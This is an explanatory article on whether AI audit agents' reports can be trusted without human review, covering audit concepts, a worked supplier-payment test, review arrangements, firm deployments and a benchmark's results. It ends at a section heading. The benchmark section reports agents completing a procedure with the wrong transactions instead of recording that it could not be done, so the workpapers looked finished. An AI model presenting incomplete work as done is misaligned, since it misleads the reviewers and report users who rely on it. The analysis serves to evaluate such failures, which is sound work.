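# AI agents in auditing and assurance: can their reports be trusted without manual review?

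## What is an audit agent, and where does it work?

An audit is a structured check of whether an organisation's records, processes or conduct meet a stated standard. It ends in a report that gives people who could not do the checking themselves confidence that a conclusion is right. This confidence is called assurance. Shareholders and lenders rely on an external auditor for an opinion on a company's accounts, while the board relies on internal auditors to find out whether the company's safeguards work.

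An audit agent is an AI system, built on a language model, that carries out several steps of audit or assurance work towards a goal without an instruction for each step. It may collect documents, run tests, write up the results and draft the report. Audit firms, internal audit departments and compliance teams have all begun to use such agents, and each must decide how much of an agent's work a person has to check before the report goes out.

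### From a criterion to a report

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the main professional body for internal auditors, defines assurance in the glossary of its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) as a statement meant to raise confidence about an organisation's governance, risk management and controls "when compared to established criteria". Auditors need these criteria because they can't establish that a company handles its payments "well", only whether the payments meet a specific rule. For example, a rule might require every supplier payment to be approved before it is made by someone with authority to approve that amount.

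Here the approval is the control, an action that people in the organisation take to manage a risk, in this case fraud or error. To test the control, the auditor picks some payments and looks for their approvals. The approval records and the policy on who may approve what are the evidence. The auditor records the procedure, the evidence and the conclusion in a workpaper, in enough detail for a colleague to repeat the test. A payment that breaks the rule is an exception. Exceptions that matter become a finding, which the IIA defines as a gap between the criteria and the actual condition of what is being audited. A finding in a report normally also gives a cause and a severity.

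*16 sample AI agents for Internal Audit*, a guide for internal auditors from the accounting firm Grant Thornton, gives the chain in reverse, from conclusion to procedure to evidence. A statement in an audit report is credible only if someone can trace it back through the procedure to the evidence. In internal audit, this is usually the engagement supervisor, whose duties may include approving the plan of work, the workpapers and the final report.

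External auditors concentrate on material errors, which are those that could reasonably be expected to change the decisions of people who use the accounts. They set an amount of money as a working threshold. Internal auditors use a looser idea that the IIA calls significance, which is the relative importance of a matter, judged by its size, nature, relevance and impact.

Audits give "reasonable, not absolute, assurance", according to *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), which the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, wrote for audit firms' technical teams. Reasonable assurance means high confidence that a conclusion is right. (Internal auditors may also give limited assurance, which takes less work and supports less confidence.) Sampling is one reason the confidence falls short of certainty. If 5% of a company's payments lack proper approval, a random sample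 of 40 will still contain none of them about 13% of the time, and an auditor who made no mistakes would then report a clean result. An agent's report can therefore be useful without being infallible, as long as it reaches the level of confidence stated in it.

### The three lines, and the external auditor outside them

The same test can serve different readers, depending on who runs it. The IIA sorts the roles inside an organisation with its Three Lines Model, which appeared in 2013 as the Three Lines of Defense. The IIA revised and renamed the model in 2020 (IIA, 2020), then reissued it on July 8, 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the latest revision keeps the core structure.

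The first line is the management that runs the business and owns its risks. For supplier payments, that means the managers who approve invoices and the finance staff who pay them. The second line is the risk management and compliance functions, which provide expertise, monitor the business and challenge it. A compliance team may run the payment test every month, but it is still part of management. In the previous version of the model, the IIA described second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines.

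Internal audit is the third line. It answers to the board, usually through an audit committee, and makes no management decisions. It does not give assurance on any activity it is, or recently was, responsible for. All three lines work at the same time, despite the numbering.

The IIA gives external assurance providers, such as the auditor of a company's accounts, a separate role outside the three lines. They provide additional assurance, either to satisfy laws and regulators or because the board or management has asked for it.

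These boundaries are less clear in practice. The risk commentator Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, objects that the 2026 wording defines the second line so broadly that information security and finance fall into two lines at once. His objection is reasonable, and a company that deploys an agent should classify it by who receives its report and what they will do with it. The same software, run on the same payments, could produce a monitoring note for the finance director, a finding for the audit committee, or evidence for the external auditor's file.

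### From answering a prompt to pursuing a goal

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce text in response to a prompt. Someone can paste in an invoice and an approval email and ask whether the two match. The model answers, but the person chooses the documents and decides what to do next.

An agent puts such a model inside software that lets it continue working. The FRC describes the parts. A language model acting as orchestrator interprets the goal, breaks it into tasks, combines the results and proposes whether to repeat a step. A workflow engine, which is ordinary software, controls which component runs next, what prompt it receives and what happens after an error. Retrieval components fetch documents and place the relevant passages in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can consider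 at once. Because language models are often poor at arithmetic, a well-designed agent passes calculations to a separate tool. Other connectors may let the agent send an email or query a payment system. The same model may also criticise its own draft when given a different prompt.

Designers choose how much freedom the orchestrator has. They can let it devise the programme of work, which makes the agent more flexible, but the FRC warns that this may carry greater risk. Or they can fix the steps in advance and leave the model to carry them out. The orchestrator needs very little freedom for a routine test of payment approvals, because the steps hardly change from month to month.

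Firms use the word "agent" differently. In EY's *Agentic AI*, an agent is a "digital teammate" with a single task, and an "agentic system" is a group of agents under an orchestrator. EY gives the example of a system that takes in a client's transactions every day, reconciles them, flags anomalies, requests supporting evidence and passes only the unresolved items to the audit team. Grant Thornton describes more modest agents that draft a document, check it against audit criteria and hand it to an auditor to finish. Agents can also review other people's audits. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) lists, among the uses of AI, assessing whether the evidence that internal audit has gathered supports its conclusions.

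Both accounting firms have a stake in the technology, and they describe a design. EY promises "a leap forward in engagement accuracy" but gives no measurement.

### One test, followed through

Suppose a company made 6,000 supplier payments between January and June 2026. An internal auditor draws 40 of them at random and gives an agent the goal of checking whether someone with authority approved each payment before the money left.

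The agent starts with five inputs:

- the list of 40 payments, with amounts and dates
- the company's policy, under which a department manager may approve up to £10,000, a division head up to £50,000, and only the finance director anything larger
- the approval log from the payment system
- a staff list that shows who held which post, and when
- access to a mailbox where managers file approvals and temporary delegations.

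The agent uses the goal and the policy to draw up three questions for each payment. Does an approval exist? Does it predate the payment? Did the approver's limit on that day cover the amount? That makes 120 checks. The agent retrieves the log entries and the staff records, and code compares names, dates and amounts. Thirty-six payments pass all three checks.

The remaining four take more work. For payment 7, the log shows an approver whose limit is too low, and the agent finds nothing in the mailbox that would make the approval valid. For payment 19, a deputy approved the invoice on behalf of a division head, so the agent searches for a delegation letter and finds one. For payment 28, the log has no entry, but the mailbox contains an approval sent the day before the payment. For payment 33, the agent finds no approval in either place, so it emails the accounts payable team to ask for one,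 and the team replies that it has no record of any.

The workpaper states the purpose of the test, the source of the payment list, the way the auditor drew the sample and the three questions. Then it gives a line for each payment, with a reference to the document behind it. Five of the 40 lines might look like this:

| Payment | Amount | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £6,200 | Log: department manager approved before payment | Pass |
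| 7 | £14,300 | Log: department manager approved; limit £10,000 | Exception |
| 19 | £22,500 | Deputy approved on 17 March; delegation ended on 13 March | Exception |
| 28 | £8,900 | Email: department manager approved the day before payment | Pass |
| 33 | £3,750 | No approval in log or mailbox; accounts payable has none | Exception |

The agent uses the workpaper to draft the sentence that appears in the report: "Three of the 40 supplier payments in the sample (7.5%) lacked approval from someone authorized to approve the amount."

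That sentence rests on 40 separate conclusions, and the audit committee sees none of them. If the agent had misread the end date in the delegation letter, the report would give two exceptions and 5%, and it would look just as sound. The test also doesn't show what caused the exceptions. The payment system may not enforce the limits, or managers may be able to override them, and somebody has to find out. If the agent fills in a cause based on what is usual in other companies, it puts an unsupported statement into the report, however plausible.

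A script could have handled the 36 easy payments without a language model. The agent is useful for the others, where the answer may depend on finding a letter or an email and reading it correctly.

The three exceptions total £40,550, and how much they matter depends on the reader. The amount is trivial to an external auditor who has set materiality at £1 million, and the accounts may contain no error at all if the goods arrived and the prices were right. But the auditor would still hesitate to rely on the approval control. The amount hardly matters to the audit committee, because the exceptions show that money can leave the company without proper authority.

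### Four ways to place people around the agent

**Manual review** means that a competent person checks every conclusion against its evidence before the report goes out. For the payments test, the reviewer opens the records for all 40, including the 37 that passed. In one of the FRC's worked examples, a hypothetical audit firm uses a tool to summarise a company's board minutes. The tool helps the auditors focus on the passages that matter, but they must still read the minutes themselves to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate.

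**Approval at set points** involves a person at chosen stages of the work. The FRC calls these control points and treats oversight there as a separate activity from review of the final output. An auditor might approve the three questions before the agent begins, authorise the email to accounts payable, decide how to interpret the delegation letter, and sign off the draft. Nobody rechecks the 36 easy payments. This arrangement is good at stopping early errors that would affect all the later work. If the agent had loaded last year's approval limits, for example, an auditor checking the plan could catch the mistake before the test began. The arrangement is much weaker where the agent selects which cases to refer to a person, because an agent that misreads the letter and detects no uncertainty will not refer it.

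In a **sampled review**, a person checks only some of the agent's conclusions, chosen at random or by risk. If one of the 40 conclusions is wrong and the reviewer checks ten at random, the sample has a 25% chance of including it. That is weak protection for a single report, but checks across many reports give an estimate of how often the agent errs. The selection method also limits which errors the reviewer can find. A reviewer who checks only the three exceptions the agent flagged can find a false alarm but not an exception that the agent passed.

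The last possibility is **issue with no human check**, where the agent finishes the draft and the system sends it to the audit committee. The FRC's nearest example is a hypothetical firm whose tool reads a company's sales contracts, scores each one for the risk that the company has misstated revenue, and selects those above a threshold. By default no person checks the individual scores, so the firm treats the tool's performance in testing as a good proxy for its performance in use. The example does not give firms permission to issue reports unchecked, because auditors still test the selected contracts and consider whether the selection fits what they know of the company, and the tool can refer doubtful cases to them. In the payments test, by contrast, the agent's output is the conclusion, and no human test follows it.

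Trusting a report "without manual review" can mean either that people review only a sample or that reports are issued with no human check. The phrase does not cover approval at set points, because a person must still approve each report. However, an approver who signs without opening anything has in effect checked nothing.

Reviewing a sample of the agent's conclusions and issuing its report with no human check need different justifications, apart from the question of which its users' professional standards allow. The case for sampled review rests largely on the sample. A company has to show that the reviewer checks enough conclusions, including passes as well as exceptions, and can recognise an error. It also needs a rule for what to do after finding an error, such as opening all 40 payments. With no human check, nobody will catch a mistake in the current report, so nearly all the confidence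 has to come from earlier tests of the agent. Those tests count only as far as today's payments resemble the tested ones and the agent has not changed since. A year of good results on a tidy electronic log would be little evidence that the agent works at a newly acquired subsidiary where managers approve invoices with a rubber stamp and a signature.

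## What do firms gain from audit agents?

The internal auditor in the payments test looked at 40 of 6,000 payments because checking all of them by hand would have taken months. An agent could go through all of them. Supporters expect agents to test every item, work all year round, follow the same procedure each time, leave a complete log and cost less. These advantages are real but conditional, and the largest savings require people to check less of the agents' work.

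### Testing every payment

Samples usually catch common failures but often miss rare ones. If only 6 of the 6,000 payments lack proper approval, a random sample of 40 has about a 4% chance of including any of them. A fraud may involve only a few payments, which is a strong argument for testing the whole population.

Auditors have long used ordinary software to run simple tests on whole populations. An agent can extend these tests to payments for which the approval log is inconclusive. The sample of 40 contained 4 such payments, so the full list may contain about 600.

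PwC, one of the Big Four accounting firms, already has a tool, Evidence Match, for part of this work. It handles different types of document, matches them across large populations and records an audit trail, according to the Dutch trade site Accountancy Vanmorgen (2025). CFO Brew (2025) reports that PwC expects to use such a tool for payables, receivables, fixed assets and cash, and that the firm sees the real value in analysing the anomalies left after matching.

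Testing more items can mean weaker evidence about each one. An auditor checking 40 payments can telephone an approver, while an agent checking 6,000 may only compare log entries. If the log had recorded the deputy's approval of payment 19 under the division head's name, an agent that only compared entries would have passed the payment.

Testing every payment also produces more false alarms. If the agent finds all six bad payments but wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, someone has to work through about 126 exceptions to find the six that are real. And testing every payment on the list can't find a payment that is missing from it, or show that a supplier with perfect paperwork actually exists.

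### Testing all year

A half-yearly test may reveal in July that a manager has been overriding approval limits since January. An agent that runs every night could flag the first override the next morning, before the manager repeats it. PwC Australia (2025) describes real-time analysis of full populations as a benefit of its new $1 billion audit platform. It was piloting the platform on five clients and plans to use it for all of them by 2028.

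Continuous testing needs permanent access to the company's systems and an up-to-date approval policy and staff list. If a department manager's approval limit rises in March and nobody updates the agent's records, it will report false exceptions every night until someone does. Someone must also deal with the alerts promptly, or the company gains little from receiving them early.

The Irish Times reports that the FRC warned in 2026 of a "distinct threat" to auditors' integrity and independence if they use insights from agents to advise the companies they audit. An external auditor can tell a client about a control failure sooner, but can't turn the nightly results into a consulting service. Internal auditors face a similar problem if managers start treating the nightly test as their own control, because internal audit would then be running part of the process it has to assess.

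### The same procedure, with a full log

Audit agents can make a firm's work more consistent. Junior auditors may interpret the same delegation letter differently, and may be less careful when tired, but a well-designed agent applies the same checks to every payment. PwC UK's *Transparency Report 2025* offers clients "one consistent audit experience across the globe". Audits done by people also have deficiencies, so consistency is worth having even if the agent is imperfect.

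But a uniform procedure can repeat the same mistake throughout an audit. If the agent misreads stamped approvals, it may do so at every subsidiary that uses stamps, whereas mistakes by ten auditors would probably be more scattered. A repeated mistake is easier to correct once someone finds it, but it does more damage until then. A language model can also answer the same question differently on two occasions, though designers can reduce this variation by fixing the steps in advance.

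Perhaps the most underrated gain is a log of the agent's work. The software around the model can record every document the agent retrieves and every query it sends, with the time of each. A reviewer could then establish whether the agent ever opened the delegation letter, which is hard to establish about a human colleague. The reviewer would still have to open the letter to check that the agent had read the end date correctly. Three checks on each of 6,000 payments would produce 18,000 entries, which help only if someone can search them and has a reason to look.

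### The cost of checking the agent

Audit agents appear to work much faster than auditors. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark built from audit workpapers, the agents' median run times were 7 to 12 minutes, while auditors were estimated to need 2 to 12 hours for the same tasks. The estimates leave out senior review and the correction of mistakes, so they don't show how much time a firm would save.

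Review time can decide whether there is a saving at all. Suppose that an auditor needs ten minutes to test a payment by hand, and four minutes to check an agent's conclusion against the evidence:

| Arrangement | Human time |
|---|---|
| 40 payments, tested by hand | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 40 payments, tested by an agent, every conclusion checked | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 6,000 payments, tested by hand | 1,000 hours |
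| 6,000 payments, tested by an agent, every conclusion checked | 400 hours |

When the agent tests the sample of 40, it saves four hours even if people review every result. If it tests the whole population, reviewing every result takes 60 times as long as the company's current manual test of the sample, and hardly any company would pay for that. A company can therefore afford to test everything only if people review just some of the results, and it then needs another reason to trust the rest.

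PwC tells internal auditors that their bottleneck is moving "from execution to judgment". An agent can flag exceptions much faster than an audit team can decide what they mean.

### KPMG's Project Exponential

In 2026 KPMG tried using AI agents across an entire audit. The project, code-named Exponential, used more than 100 agents to review the financial statements of a company KPMG didn't name in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized companies listed in London. Auditors had used AI for particular tasks before, but nobody had used it across all phases of a large UK audit, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times.

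The experiment ran alongside a conventional audit by KPMG's accountants. KPMG relied only on the conventional audit when it signed off the company's accounts, so a mistake by an agent could not have affected the published opinion.

A team built the agents in four months. Different agents handled different parts of the audit, worked with one another autonomously and suggested next steps. They gathered, analysed and documented data, and drafted conclusions. Staff set the agents' objectives and gave them information about the company's business and its previous audits. Staff also checked the work periodically and challenged the conclusions before finalising the experimental opinion, which an audit partner then "signed off".

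Two partners and a director took part, along with senior managers and junior staff who built and ran the agents, so this was far from issuing a report with no human check. Cath Burnet, KPMG's UK head of audit, said the team had a "different shape and size" from a normal audit team and that human involvement remained "critical".

Burnet also said that in several cases the AI "was able to go so much deeper" than the regular team, and that it sometimes asked "better questions". In one area, a person had to step in after an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents. This failure matters because comparing a requirement with what a company has done is the basic operation of an audit. The press report doesn't say how the failure was noticed or whether the agent had flagged any difficulty.

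KPMG plans to extend the project to up to 20 larger audits and hopes eventually to offer AI-based audits to clients. Burnet said the technology was not yet available at the scale needed for thousands of audits. Some companies may not want the service, and few have data "clean" enough for agents to work with. The need for clean data matters for the whole-population argument because companies with untidy records may be the ones whose records an auditor most wants to check in full.

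The published accounts give no error rate or miss rate. They also omit how many false alarms the agents raised, how many conclusions staff corrected, and whether the two audits disagreed on anything material. KPMG declined to disclose the exact size of the team. The technology site ITPro asked for further details but had received no response when it published *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme*. KPMG gave the FRC a high-level overview. Burnet said KPMG's system offers "full traceability", recording the agents' interactions with documents down to individual characters, so KPMG may have the data for a proper evaluation.

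A parallel audit is a good way to test audit agents. KPMG could list the problems that both audits found, those that only the agents found and those that only the accountants found, then have someone independent settle the disagreements. The third list would give a lower limit on what the agents missed, because problems that both audits missed would stay hidden unless KPMG had planted errors beforehand. Without such figures, Project Exponential shows only that agents can complete an audit with supervision. Burnet's comments about depth and better questions are encouraging, but they come from an executive of a firm that hopes to sell the service.

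### Deployments at PwC, EY and KPMG

Andy Hammond, PwC's global assurance leader, told the Financial Times that the firm has run several parallel audits, testing AI extensively without relying on it. The newspaper's report includes no results. Accounting Today reports that PwC expects its AI tools in the United States to cover every step of an audit, from planning to the final review of the financial statements, within 2026. Auditors may still connect those steps, so this is a smaller claim than saying an agent will carry out an audit from beginning to end.

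Other agents are already used in real audits. KPMG (2025) announced agents that check recorded expenses against supporting documents (vouching) and search for liabilities that a company has failed to record. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) described a planned pilot of agents that choose and direct other agents, starting with tests of physical assets and revenue processes.

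EY has announced the broadest roll-out. In April 2026, EY (2026) said it was embedding a multi-agent system in EY Canvas, the platform that its 130,000 assurance staff use on 160,000 audits. The platform processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year, and EY expects the agents to support all audit activities by 2028. These figures measure the platform's size, not how many tests the agents perform or how often their conclusions are correct. EY says that "extensive and successful testing and piloting" preceded the roll-out, but its announcement contains no accuracy figures or measured time savings.

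### What internal auditors use AI for

Internal auditors commonly use AI, but much of that use is for writing. The research firm Gartner (2026) polled 743 audit professionals during a webinar and reported in August that 93% of audit leaders used AI in some way. Sixty per cent of respondents used it to draft audit issues, ratings or reports, but only 30% used it for audit testing and 12% for quality assurance reviews. Corporate Compliance Insights lists code and scripts separately, at 27%, though some press reports apply the 30% to testing and scripting together.

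Twice as many respondents used AI to draft the report as to do the testing behind it. A drafting tool may save time without increasing the number of payments tested, and it can introduce false statements into the report.

The 93% probably overstates use across the profession. The accounting news site Going Concern pointed out that respondents were attending a webinar about prioritising uses of AI in audit. People with no interest in the subject would have stayed away. The figure also covers any use of AI, including tidying up an email with a chatbot. An earlier survey by Gartner (2026), of 119 chief audit executives in August 2025, found that 83% of audit functions were piloting or using AI. The surveys covered different groups, so the two figures don't give a reliable growth rate.

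Many audit departments cannot say what they have gained from AI. In a May survey of 161 chief audit executives, published in September, Gartner (2026) found that 54% had not begun to measure the return on their use of AI. Only 15% of audit functions had defined, organised uses for it. About half reported that individuals used AI tools as they saw fit, which undermines any claim that their procedures are uniform.

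Externally audited companies are also divided. Half of the finance leaders surveyed by the Financial Education and Research Foundation said AI had improved the quality of their latest audit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Finance Executives Set High Bar as Outside Auditors Turn to AI* (2026). Those audits covered 2024 accounts and came before the recent roll-outs of agents, and a client's impression of quality is weak evidence of whether the auditor missed errors.

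### Two field studies

Better measurements of productivity come from bookkeeping. *Human + AI in Accounting*, by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, combined surveys of 277 accountants with transaction data from 79 small and mid-sized firms. A maker of AI-based accounting software supplied the data. The surveys took place in November 2024 and March 2025, according to *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's summary of the paper.

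Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't. They spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours less in a 40-hour week, and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. CFO Brew (2025) notes that the researchers found no significant difference in the number of unique clients overall, so the 55% may mean that accountants attended to the same clients more often.

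It's also hard to tell how much of the difference AI caused. Choi and Xie acknowledge in their trial registration that the firms chose to adopt it. Better-organised firms may both adopt new software and close their books early. The researchers therefore planned an experiment with about 300 accountants, in which a randomly chosen group would receive AI assistance. In a pilot, the assisted participants categorised accounts faster and more accurately, but the registry still listed the full trial as in development in April 2025.

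Choi and Xie's main measure of quality was the level of detail in the ledger, which rose by 12%. A more detailed ledger is easier to audit, but a specific entry can still be in the wrong account. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, the researchers also found that accountants tended to follow the AI's suggestions on uncertain transactions. *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* (Murray, 2025) reports that more complex work such as auditing was "largely untouched", so the 55% can't be assumed to apply to an audit team.

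*Leveraging ChatGPT for Enhancing the Internal Audit Process* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2024) describes how internal auditors at the energy company Uniper began using ChatGPT in preparation, fieldwork and reporting. The auditors estimated efficiency gains of 50% to 80% from initial tests on various processes, including identifying risks, preparing interviews, analysing text and writing reports. They also made AI-generated videos to explain findings to executives. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* lists misinformation, data security and a loss of personal expression in reports among the risks.

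Uniper's figures are estimates for selected tasks in one department, and ChatGPT helped with individual steps rather than running a test by itself. Cutting the time for a task by 80% shortens the whole audit by 8% if that task takes up a tenth of it. Still, the case makes it plausible that drafting and preparation become much quicker, and these were the most common uses Gartner found.

### Who keeps the savings?

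If AI agents make audits cheaper to perform, audit firms could lower their fees or keep the savings as profit. They could also spend the time saved on harder questions. KPMG acknowledged "clear time-saving opportunities" from Project Exponential but declined to say whether fees would fall. The Irish Times reports that KPMG International has already negotiated a lower fee from its own auditor on the grounds that AI would make the work cheaper.

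Savings from AI don't necessarily mean fewer auditors. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (*Management Science*, 2025) found that employment rose by 4.3% on average at audit offices that adopted AI. However, an early version of the paper won an award in 2021, so the result reflects older forms of AI and doesn't show how agents will affect staffing.

Wendy Russell, head of audit at Grant Thornton in the UK, fears that competition to offer the fastest and cheapest automated audit could become a "race to the bottom". She told the Financial Times that an audit involves hundreds or thousands of individual judgments, not just mechanical number processing, according to the Greek business site ot.gr. But Grant Thornton says that 83% of its staff use generative AI every week, and it is testing a method in which auditors form their own view before they see the AI's.

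Grant Thornton has a commercial interest in this warning, because the Big Four can afford systems that smaller firms would struggle to pay for, but the warning makes economic sense. A company choosing an auditor can easily compare fees and timetables, but it can hardly tell how many errors each firm would miss. If one firm lowers its fee by cutting review, the client sees the lower price immediately, while shareholders and lenders may learn about a missed error years later or never. A careful firm then has to match the price or lose the work.

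Company audits have the same problem on a smaller scale. A finance director can see that internal audit's budget has fallen by a third, but has no figure for how many exceptions the audit agent missed. Published miss rates would let buyers and boards compare agents on more than price and speed.

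## How often do agents get audit work right?

The best public evidence comes from external audit. In the main experiment of *FinancialAuditBench*, the most accurate of eleven AI models met about 96% of the individual scored checks, and it met every check in 69% of the workpapers it completed. The 69% figure matters more if nobody will correct the workpapers afterwards. There is less evidence on compliance work, and there seems to be no published measurement for internal audit.

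### Ninety tasks at six invented companies

Real audit files are confidential, so the researchers invented six companies in manufacturing and staffing and generated their records with software. Each company has 179 files on average, including ledgers, invoices, payroll registers and bank confirmations. The files have to agree with one another, because an auditor may trace a sale from the ledger to the invoice and then to the shipping record. To keep the figures plausible, the researchers used statistics from real audits, adding random noise to protect individual clients. Auditors spent more than 1,100 hours building and reviewing the material.

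The agent has to complete 45 workpapers, seven or eight for each company. For each one, it receives the company's files, the audit plan, the assessed risks and a blank workpaper that specifies the procedures. It has to find the evidence, carry out the procedures and record the results. This is the work of a junior auditor, since somebody else has already decided what to test. In another 45 tasks, the agent has to correct a completed workpaper.

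Licensed auditors prepared or reviewed the reference answers and revised the marking schemes, which contain about ten checks per workpaper. A check might test whether the agent recorded a certain transaction correctly or reached the right conclusion. Software marks the workpapers, using a language model to judge tables that an auditor could validly fill in several ways. A workpaper passes only if it meets every applicable check, and its partial-credit score is the share of checks it meets.

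All-or-nothing marking is harsh, but it suits unreviewed work because a reader who relies on a workpaper doesn't know which entries are wrong. However, many wrong entries would not change an audit opinion. The scores also combine missed problems with false alarms and clerical slips, so they don't measure how often agents miss problems.

### Eleven models, eight attempts each

Each model attempted every completion task eight times, which produced 3,960 workpapers:

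| Model | Every check met | Partial credit | Tasks passed in all eight attempts | Tasks passed at least once | Mean cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 69.17% | 95.84% | 44% | 87% | $3.30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 65.83% | 94.81% | 31% | 82% | $6.49 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 47.22% | 91.12% | 18% | 64% | $1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44.17% | 89.41% | 18% | 64% | $0.91 |
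| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 43.61% | 90.95% | 13% | 76% | $2.96 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 40.28% | 88.66% | 7% | 64% | $0.40 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.44% | 89.62% | 13% | 67% | $1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 33.06% | 88.31% | 2% | 60% | $0.14 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 29.44% | 87.56% | 16% | 58% | $0.63 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 28.89% | 86.01% | 0% | 58% | $0.63 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 27.50% | 87.88% | 18% | 44% | $1.80 |

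The ranking depends partly on "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Most models ran at medium, but the researchers also ran GPT-6 Astra at other levels. Its pass rate was 23.61% at the lowest and 71.11% at the highest, slightly above Opus 5.5 at medium. The highest setting cost $8.27 per attempt and took 25 minutes instead of 8. Opus 5.5 might also improve with more effort, but the researchers didn't test that.

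A firm can't tell how accurate its agent is just by knowing which model it uses. If someone lowers the effort setting to save money, the same agent may fail much more often, and its reports may look no different.

### From 96% of checks to 69% of workpapers

If an agent had a 95.84% chance of getting each check right, independently of the others, its chance of getting all ten right would be 0.9584 to the tenth power, or about 65%. Opus 5.5 did slightly better, at 69.17%, which suggests that its errors cluster a little within workpapers. But independent errors would still explain most of the gap between 95.84% and 69.17%.

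For 95% of ten-check workpapers to be free of errors, an agent would need to get 99.5% of checks right. Its error rate per check would have to fall from about 4.2% to 0.5%, an eightfold improvement.

The supplier payments test in the first section rested on 40 conclusions, but 36 of the 40 payments were so easy that a script could have handled them. If the agent gets all of those right and has a 95.84% chance of getting each of the other four right, 84% of its reports will be free of errors. Applying 95.84% accuracy to all 40 conclusions is too pessimistic. It implies that only 18% of such reports would be free of errors and that the average report would contain 1.7 wrong conclusions.

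So the number of difficult items matters more than the length of the report. If the company tests all 6,000 payments and 600 of them are difficult, the same error rate would produce about 25 wrong conclusions. Almost no such report would be entirely correct, although one might still give a good estimate of how often approvals are missing.

### The same workpapers keep failing

Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 20 of the 45 tasks (44.44%), failed all eight on six, and had mixed results on the other 19. If it had the same 69.17% chance of passing on every task, it would pass all eight attempts on only about 5% of tasks and almost never fail all eight.

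The failures therefore cluster on particular tasks, and repetition alone won't remove them. When Opus 5.5 fails a task, a second attempt passes only about 30% of the time. Outside a benchmark, nobody would know that the first attempt had failed. A firm could run its agent several times and refer any disagreement to a person, which would help with many of the 19 mixed tasks but much less with tasks where the agent makes the same mistake every time.

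Some of the clustering follows the type of work:

| Workpaper | Average pass rate, all models | Partial credit, Opus 5.5 | Estimated time for an auditor | Median time for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal-entry completeness | 95% | 100% | 2–4 hours | 7 minutes |
| Accounts payable | 68% | 100% | 4–6 hours | 9 minutes |
| Cash | 56% | 99% | 3–5 hours | 8 minutes |
| Fixed assets | 54% | 96% | 2–4 hours | 8 minutes |
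| Debt | 52% | almost 100% | 3–5 hours | 8 minutes |
| Journal-entry risk testing | 17% | 97% | 6–10 hours | 12 minutes |
| Revenue | 8% | 88% | 8–12 hours | 10 minutes |
| Accounts receivable | 4% | 89% | 6–10 hours | 12 minutes |

Agents nearly always succeeded at checking that a list of journal entries (the individual bookings in a company's ledger) was complete, which is largely a matter of reconciling totals. They did far worse when they had to pick out and test risky entries, or trace sales and customer debts through several kinds of document.

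The three areas with the lowest pass rates also take auditors longest, so the apparent time saving is largest where an agent's work most often needs correcting. The researchers observed that workpapers with lower partial credit generally take longer to correct, and the estimates don't count that time. An agent that finishes a revenue workpaper in ten minutes may save a day, but a senior auditor may instead have to find an error in a document that nobody on the team has worked through.

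The clustering helps firms that want to introduce agents gradually. Opus 5.5 met every check on accounts payable and journal-entry completeness in all its attempts, so a firm might reasonably review those workpapers less closely than those for revenue. It would first need evidence from its own files, because the benchmark contains only a few tasks of each type.

### Four recurring mistakes

Auditors compared the agents' workpapers with reference versions and repeated some of the procedures to find out why the agents failed. They found four kinds of mistake, which can overlap.

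Agents sometimes changed one part of a workpaper without accounting for the effect on the rest. For example, an agent might add figures to a table for information only but include them in a column total, which would make the total wrong even if each figure were accurate.

Agents also made mistakes by searching too little. In one case, an agent opened a shipping cutoff schedule that lacked the necessary detail and concluded that the detail was unavailable, although it was in the full shipping log. In the payments test, an agent that searched only the approval log would similarly miss the approval for payment 28, which was in the mailbox, and report a false exception.

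Agents also accepted weak evidence when better evidence was available. Some checked customers' debts against the client's own list of cash receipts instead of the bank statement. If the client had invented a receipt, it could appear in both the ledger and the list, and the agent would find no discrepancy. This mistake is hard to spot in a finished workpaper because the amounts match and the cited document is real.

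The fourth mistake was completing work that should have been left open. One procedure required transactions from after the end of the financial year, which the files didn't contain. Agents used transactions from during the year instead of recording that they couldn't carry out the procedure. A reader who saw only the completed table might think the agents had done the required test.

The last two mistakes are especially dangerous in unreviewed work because they make a workpaper look more complete than it is. A reader would probably question an empty row, but is less likely to question one filled with the wrong evidence.

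Even correct workpapers could be hard to review. Agents explained at length how they had reached an answer, but were less clear about what the evidence showed. They also wrote in sentence fragments and formatted cells badly. Poor writing could easily lengthen the review and use up much of the time saved by using agents.

### Correcting a finished workpaper

In the 45 review tasks, ten models tried to correct workpapers that randomly chosen models had completed. Every model started from the same versions, 28.89% of which already passed, and had one attempt per workpaper.

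Opus 5.5 raised the number of passing workpapers from 13 to 28, a pass rate of 62.22%, and raised partial credit from 87.34% to 94.57%. The other models achieved much less. Grok 4.6 added eight passing workpapers, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 added two each. All ten models raised the average score, but some workpapers scored lower than before.

Even with the best reviewer, 17 of the 45 workpapers still failed, which matters for any plan to replace human reviewers with a second agent. Starting from a draft did not appear to help Opus 5.5, which passed 62% of the time with a draft and 69.17% with a blank template. The sample is small enough that this difference could be chance.

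### Are the scores too high or too low?

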